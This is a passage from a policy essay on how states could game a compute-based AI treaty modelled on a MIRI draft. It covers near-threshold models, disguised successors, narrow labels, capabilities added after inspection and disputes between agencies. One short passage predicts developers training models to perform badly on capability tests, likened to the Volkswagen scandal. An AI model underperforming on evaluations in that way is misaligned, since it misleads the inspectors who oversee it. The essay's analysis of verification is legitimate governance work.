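Slow cables could make some of the accounting unnecessary. Training across many chips requires them to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. This would hinder large training runs while still allowing the chips to run finished models for users. But one group could do the protein retraining in about ten minutes if the work were split efficiently among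 its chips.

Many of the proposed techniques also need years of development. Rerunning a rival's work, for example, requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They think physical access can often replace missing technology, so inspectors might use cameras and site visits until better chips are available.

Armed forces would be the least willing to grant that access. The MIRI draft allows less physical access for foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, and Scher and colleagues mention military and intelligence data centres as likely candidates. They also say it is much easier to check whether somebody is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. The navy's campaign planner already exists and would probably run in one of those data centres.

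## How a narrow AI definition would probably be gamed

A government that owned something like the navy's campaign planner would want to keep improving it, even under a treaty. Past disputes over treaty terms and export rules suggest six things that would probably happen if an agreement like the MIRI draft were in force and neither Washington nor Beijing wanted to break it openly. The two best-supported predictions are that developers would build models just inside any numerical limit, and that governments would settle the most awkward cases with promises or exemptions for named models. The least certain is that agencies within one government would disagree about a rival's model, because the Backfire dispute is the only evidence for it.

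### Models built just inside a limit

When a rule sets a numerical limit, designers tend to aim just inside it. Japan did this under an arms treaty with the guns of its Mogami-class cruisers, and Nvidia did it under export controls with its chips for China. An AI developer could get more ability out of a permitted amount of compute by using better data and methods, or by training a small model on the answers of a large one (distillation). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute.

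Several writers expect this kind of gaming under existing laws. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who wrote that the EU's threshold encourages companies "to optimize models to fall under the threshold" without necessarily making them less dangerous. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) makes the same prediction.

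A fixed compute limit would also weaken without deliberate gaming. The MIRI draft prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, it falls 27-fold in three years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one that took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP three years earlier, which is above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

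The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a fall of about 2.1 times a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) about six times, with a range from 1 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six. Epoch AI's author guesses ten. A month after publishing its draft agreement, MIRI published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which finds a fall of 16 to 60 times a year in recent data and expects about 20 for the next year, though anything from 2 to 200 would not be very surprising.

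| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | After three years, a 10²⁴ FLOP run matches an earlier run of |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 times | 9.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 10²⁷ |
| MIRI | 20 times | 8 × 10²⁷ |

These five estimates cover different years and stages of training, so they don't measure the same thing, but their differences still matter. At a rate of six times a year, a permitted model would match one that once exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold that California and New York use (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

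*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the lowest estimate and the best argument against the whole calculation. It attributes 88 percent of the gains (on a logarithmic scale) to changes that help more as training runs get bigger, so a treaty that stopped runs from growing would also stop much of the progress. Epoch AI takes this seriously but points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusion concerns runs 100,000 times larger. The MIRI draft would also restrict research into better training methods. Progress would probably be slower under a treaty, but some past gains came from better data, and it would be hard to stop people from improving their data.

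Lowering the limit as methods improve is the obvious remedy, but it would also restrict some narrow models. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the limit would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years, and the level at which runs need approval to about 3.7 × 10²⁰. The navy's multi-sensor recogniser, at 5 × 10²², would go from needing approval to being illegal. AlphaFold 2, at 3 × 10²¹, would have needed foreign inspectors on site. Narrow models might also come to need less compute, which would reduce this effect, but nobody can guarantee that their needs would fall at the same rate.

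Adjusting a rule may not reduce gaming much. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) reports a simulation of companies that stay just inside a legal line. Ordinary adjustable regulation lowered the measure of consumer harm from 0.202 to 0.194 and had almost no effect on how many companies clustered at the line. Regulation designed specifically against gaming lowered harm by 0.025, about three times as much. Regulators can, for example, vary their enforcement margins at random, but rival governments would be very unlikely to sign a treaty with an unpredictable limit.

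### New models presented as modified old ones

The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models and train them further, up to 10²³ FLOP per run. A government would therefore gain by describing a new model as a version of an old one. The Soviets made a similar claim when they defended the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13, as did the Americans when they defended their radars in Greenland and Britain as modernised versions of older ones.

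A developer that describes a new AI model as an upgrade of an old one might be right. Developers can enlarge an existing network and continue training it, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train a comparable model from scratch. They think other ways of reusing a model can save up to about 90 percent. An AI model can be far more capable than the one it was built from and still contain most of it, whereas a missile with a new motor, airframe and guidance system keeps little of its predecessor.

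Suppose the navy gives its campaign planner twelve further training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each. Each run is within the draft's limit for further training, but together they come to 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the draft allows for an entirely new model. The draft limits each run separately and has no rule for adding them up. However, each run is above 10²² FLOP, so the navy would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for each of the twelve.

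The two governments would therefore contest the approvals instead. If the navy were American, it would present each run as a routine update. The Chinese inspector would see the code and some of the data, and could refuse the run or demand changes. The draft doesn't list the grounds for a refusal. The United States could complain, and China would have to clarify within five days. The complaint would then go to the Executive Council, which decides by consensus and would initially have only the United States and China as members. The two governments would probably trade approvals, or block each other's harmless runs along with the worrying ones.

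Training runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. The PReD researchers used about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to adapt Qwen3 for radio signals, so just over 70 adaptations of that size would total more than 10²³ FLOP without an inspector seeing any of them.

Disputes may be fewer than over the SS-25, partly because inspectors could compare a model with its supposed ancestor. The Americans never had good data on the SS-13, whereas an inspector with both models' parameters could probably tell whether one came from the other. That would expose a false claim of ancestry, but the parties could still disagree about how much a real descendant is allowed to differ.

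The best way to draft a treaty against this kind of gaming is to include a type rule for model families, like the one that counted every missile of a type as having MIRVs. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 had a similar rule, which treated unmodified copies of a covered model, lightly fine-tuned copies, and copies combined with other software as derivatives of that model. The last group would have included the navy's tool-writing planner.

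Pistillo and Villalobos propose a milder rule that counts further training only once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. They chose the figure because general performance improves measurably, by about 2 percent, when further training reaches around 14.4 percent. But a percentage threshold allows larger models more training before it counts. For a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP, 15 percent is 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, again more than the MIRI draft allows for a new model.

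A limit on total FLOP for the whole family would be stricter, but its drawbacks depend on when the counting starts. If the total includes the original training, Qwen3 is already over 10²⁴ FLOP and nobody may adapt it for any purpose, including reading X-rays. If counting starts when the treaty takes effect, ordinary adaptations remain legal, but so does everything the existing model can already do.

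### General systems with narrow military labels

A defence ministry would describe its model by the most harmless-sounding job it does. The Soviets did this with their radar near Krasnoyarsk, which they called a space-tracking station. It is the only clear case, because internal Soviet papers show that officials knew the label was weak. Other exemptions by purpose, such as the one for Soviet submarine-hunting aircraft, made the same trick possible, but they aren't evidence that anyone used it.

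Of the navy's five systems, a label would help most with the campaign planner, because "naval logistics support" would truthfully describe part of what the planner does. It would help least with the ship recogniser, which really is narrow.

Labels would mostly not matter under the MIRI draft's limit on compute. An inspector who counts operations doesn't need to know what a model is for, and the navy may run its existing planner without classifying it. But labels would matter for the draft's exemptions, one of which covers self-driving vehicles. A government could present a much larger successor to Scout AI's Fury as a self-driving system, even though Scout AI markets Fury for military fleets.

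Such labels are hard to police, as a recent proposal shows. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies slow down by moving chips away from research that makes models more capable. In their illustration, such research takes 66 percent of a company's compute without the scheme and 20 percent with it. A company could appear to comply by relabelling the research as something else. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand this, but argue that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent.

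A 6 percent error in accounting for chip-hours might be good enough for a company's public disclosures, but it would be poor protection under the MIRI draft. In a data centre with 1,000 H100 chips, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 6.4 percent of a year's chip-hours, so the error would hide nearly all of it. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, the same error could hide nine such runs.

A treaty could instead require an exempt system to be incapable of other work, as SALT II did for tankers converted from bombers. The owner might have to train it from scratch on approved data about its one subject. This rule would be fairly hard to game, since a model trained only on sonar recordings has no general abilities to conceal. But it would deny the exemption to most of what armed forces are now adopting, because the tools on GenAI.mil run on general models. It would also require a navy to show inspectors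 its sonar recordings.

### Abilities left out until after inspection

A refuelling probe lets a bomber fly farther but is a small fitting compared with the aircraft, so the Americans wanted Soviet promises about refuelling as well as range. A government could similarly show inspectors a model without the tools, data or further training that would make it general, and add them after the inspectors left.

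The treaty record includes several weapons with unused capabilities, such as the Backfire and the B-52s that did not yet carry cruise missiles. There are fewer cases of owners using such capabilities to get around a treaty. Japan fitted its Mogami-class cruisers with 8-inch guns, but only after the treaty limits had lapsed.

Adding a missing capability later is much easier with AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for the original training. It also warns that current thresholds ignore the compute a model uses while answering. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute. That would be too expensive for a chatbot company with millions of users, but a navy planning a single campaign might accept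 the expense.

A definition can also miss an ability because of how capability is measured. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss doesn't depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. An inspector who measured only loss would therefore get the same result before and after that stage. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but thinks a limit based on loss would need other measures alongside it.

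A developer could go further and train a model to do badly on the tests. *Red Teaming AI Policy* predicts that some companies will try this under the EU's rules and compares it to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road.

This prediction applies most strongly to general models with some of their abilities removed or switched off, and much less to models that are narrow from the start, because they have no general abilities to restore.

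For those, the treaty could count any ability inspectors can bring out with a fixed amount of retraining and a standard set of tools. This would extend the logic of the type rule from abilities a weapon has shown to abilities its owner could easily add. But inspectors would have to create the ability the treaty restricts, on a rival's model and inside the rival's data centre. Many harmless models would also fail the test. A small language model that translates weather reports might learn to write simple programs after a few hours of retraining, and its owner would have to get rid of it or apply for an exemption.

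### Agencies that disagree about a rival's model

In 1976 the CIA and the US Air Force gave very different estimates of the Backfire's range, and each estimate suited somebody's policy. The same could happen when agencies assess a foreign AI model. An air force that wanted money for its own AI planner would have a motive to believe that the rival's planner was general, and diplomats who had negotiated the treaty would have a motive to believe that it was narrow.

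This is the weakest of the six predictions because it rests on one well-documented disagreement. Analysts can also disagree honestly, as most of those who studied the Backfire probably did.

But the evidence about AI leaves far more room for convenient assumptions than the evidence about the Backfire did. The Air Force's estimate of the bomber's range was about 46 percent too high. If an analyst knew that a rival had trained a model with exactly 10²⁴ FLOP three years into a treaty, the efficiency estimates in the table above could imply that an equally capable model would have needed either 9.3 × 10²⁴ or 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the treaty began. The second figure is about 860 times the first, and both come from serious work. Relaxing a single assumption can change some of these estimates by nearly a factor of ten, according to Epoch AI's author.

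The MIRI draft would give rival agencies much to dispute. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, drawing on their intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned.

Access to the model itself might prevent the worst disagreements, since inspectors could test its abilities instead of estimating them from photographs. The draft lets the technical body test only models that come from declared training. Adapting the navy's planner took just 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, too little to require declaration, so the technical body would probably have no right to test it. Both governments would see the test results for declared models, but their agencies could still disagree about what the results meant.

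START I reduced this kind of argument by fixing the load and flight profile for measuring a bomber's range. An AI treaty could fix the test questions, the tools and the amount of computation per answer, and require each government to use the results in its public findings. But developers could tailor their systems to fixed tests. Finke expects companies to try hard to satisfy any condition for relaxing a treaty's limits, whatever its purpose, and they would have as much reason to try to pass a test for narrowness. He also observes that conditions that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate, a tradeoff that is probably unavoidable here. Secret questions would make the tests harder to prepare for, but then neither government could check that the other's questions were fair.

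### Exemptions by name and promises on the side

Some systems will be too valuable to give up and too general for anyone to credibly call narrow. Governments will probably leave the definition alone and make a separate arrangement for each one. The Soviets gave written assurances about the Backfire in 1979 and again in 1991, and American negotiators chose a starting date that kept the Tomahawk's early tests from counting. SALT II and START I also made special arrangements for particular Soviet naval aircraft. These cases span two treaties and both sides, so this prediction is at least as well supported as the one about numerical limits.

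The MIRI draft already lets people keep using models that existed before the agreement. A defence ministry with a half-finished AI planning system when the treaty was signed would want the cutoff date moved or the system exempted by name. Its rival might well agree in return for a similar exemption.

If both governments know what a system can do and choose to exempt it, the exemption is a bargain rather than gaming, and it may be what makes a treaty possible. Backfire production, for example, stayed close to the promised 30 a year. An exemption becomes gaming when the exempt system turns into something else but keeps the same name.

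The rapid turnover of AI models could make named exemptions more dangerous, although critics might argue that it would make them hardly matter. Models go out of date within months, while the Backfire stayed in production for more than two decades, but a new model can keep an old name. Google has used the name Gemini for several generations of models since 2023, so a treaty that exempted "Gemini" that year would have ended up exempting models far more capable than anything its negotiators had seen.

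Negotiators could avoid this by identifying the exact model with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's parameters that changes if any of them does. They could also set an expiry date and agree in advance whether the exemption was legally binding, which Carter and Brezhnev failed to do. But even a security fix that changed the parameters would then end the exemption, and the owner would have to ask for a new one. Each request would give the rival a chance to demand something in return. The fingerprint would also stay the same even if the owner connected the model to new tools.

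### Comparing the drafting answers

The remedies for these problems combine four general approaches, and each has its own weak point:

| Approach | What it does well | How a state could still game it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ban with listed exemptions | Covers new kinds of system from the start | Stretching a listed term such as "medical technology" | Harmless projects have to wait for permission |
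| Type rule for model families | Covers modified copies and abilities that are easy to restore | Hiding a model's ancestry, or training a new model on a restricted one's answers | Narrow tools count as general if they come from a general model |
| Adjustable thresholds | Keep up with better training methods | Vetoing or delaying a change | Lower limits catch more narrow models |
| Limits on chips | Avoid any judgement about purpose or generality | Designing chips around the measure, or running existing models | Large weather and protein models need exemptions |

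A broad ban puts the burden on whoever wants an exception, which is its main advantage over a list of forbidden systems. Scher and colleagues chose a very broad definition of AI for this reason. They worry that a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by methods the ban didn't cover. They admit that their definition may be too broad and needs refining so that it doesn't cover spellcheckers and image recognition.

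Any boundary will misplace some systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides developers into two groups. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden fairly harmless models, and recommends one that changes with the technology.

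Such changes would be harder to make to a treaty than to a national law. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could veto a lasting change. A government with a model just under the old limit would have the most to lose from a lower one, and it could use its veto to block the change.

Lower thresholds are unpopular within countries as well. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would impose costs on smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times higher. But days later Anthropic disclosed that most of its recent models had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often much less, even counting later stages of training. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong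 post *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring compute. A reply noted that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. Even so, a threshold high enough to satisfy Sacks might exclude many of the models that treaty negotiators would most want to cover.

Limits on chips avoid most arguments about what "narrow" means. MIRI argues that many of the problems posed by countries outside its proposed agreement disappear if those countries don't have the chips. The MIRI draft covers some of the redesigns that defeated the American export rules. It requires monitoring if a group of chips exceeds the limit on either computing capacity or memory, so changing a single feature would often not be enough to avoid monitoring. It also forbids governments from splitting up groups of chips to escape the rule.

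Better training methods weaken chip limits too. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, after three years the 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored could do the work of 432. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued, which is one reason they want to restrict research as well as chips. Chip limits also do little about the navy's planner, because running it takes far fewer chips than training a new model.

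The best combination is probably a limit on chips to prevent large new training runs, a family rule for the general models that armed forces already have, and a short list of exemptions with expiry dates. Negotiators would still need adjustable thresholds, but lowering them shouldn't depend on a rival's consent. The treaty could schedule automatic reductions that a government could stop only with the other's agreement. The schedule would have to assume a rate of progress, and published estimates range from a factor of about 2 to 60 a year.
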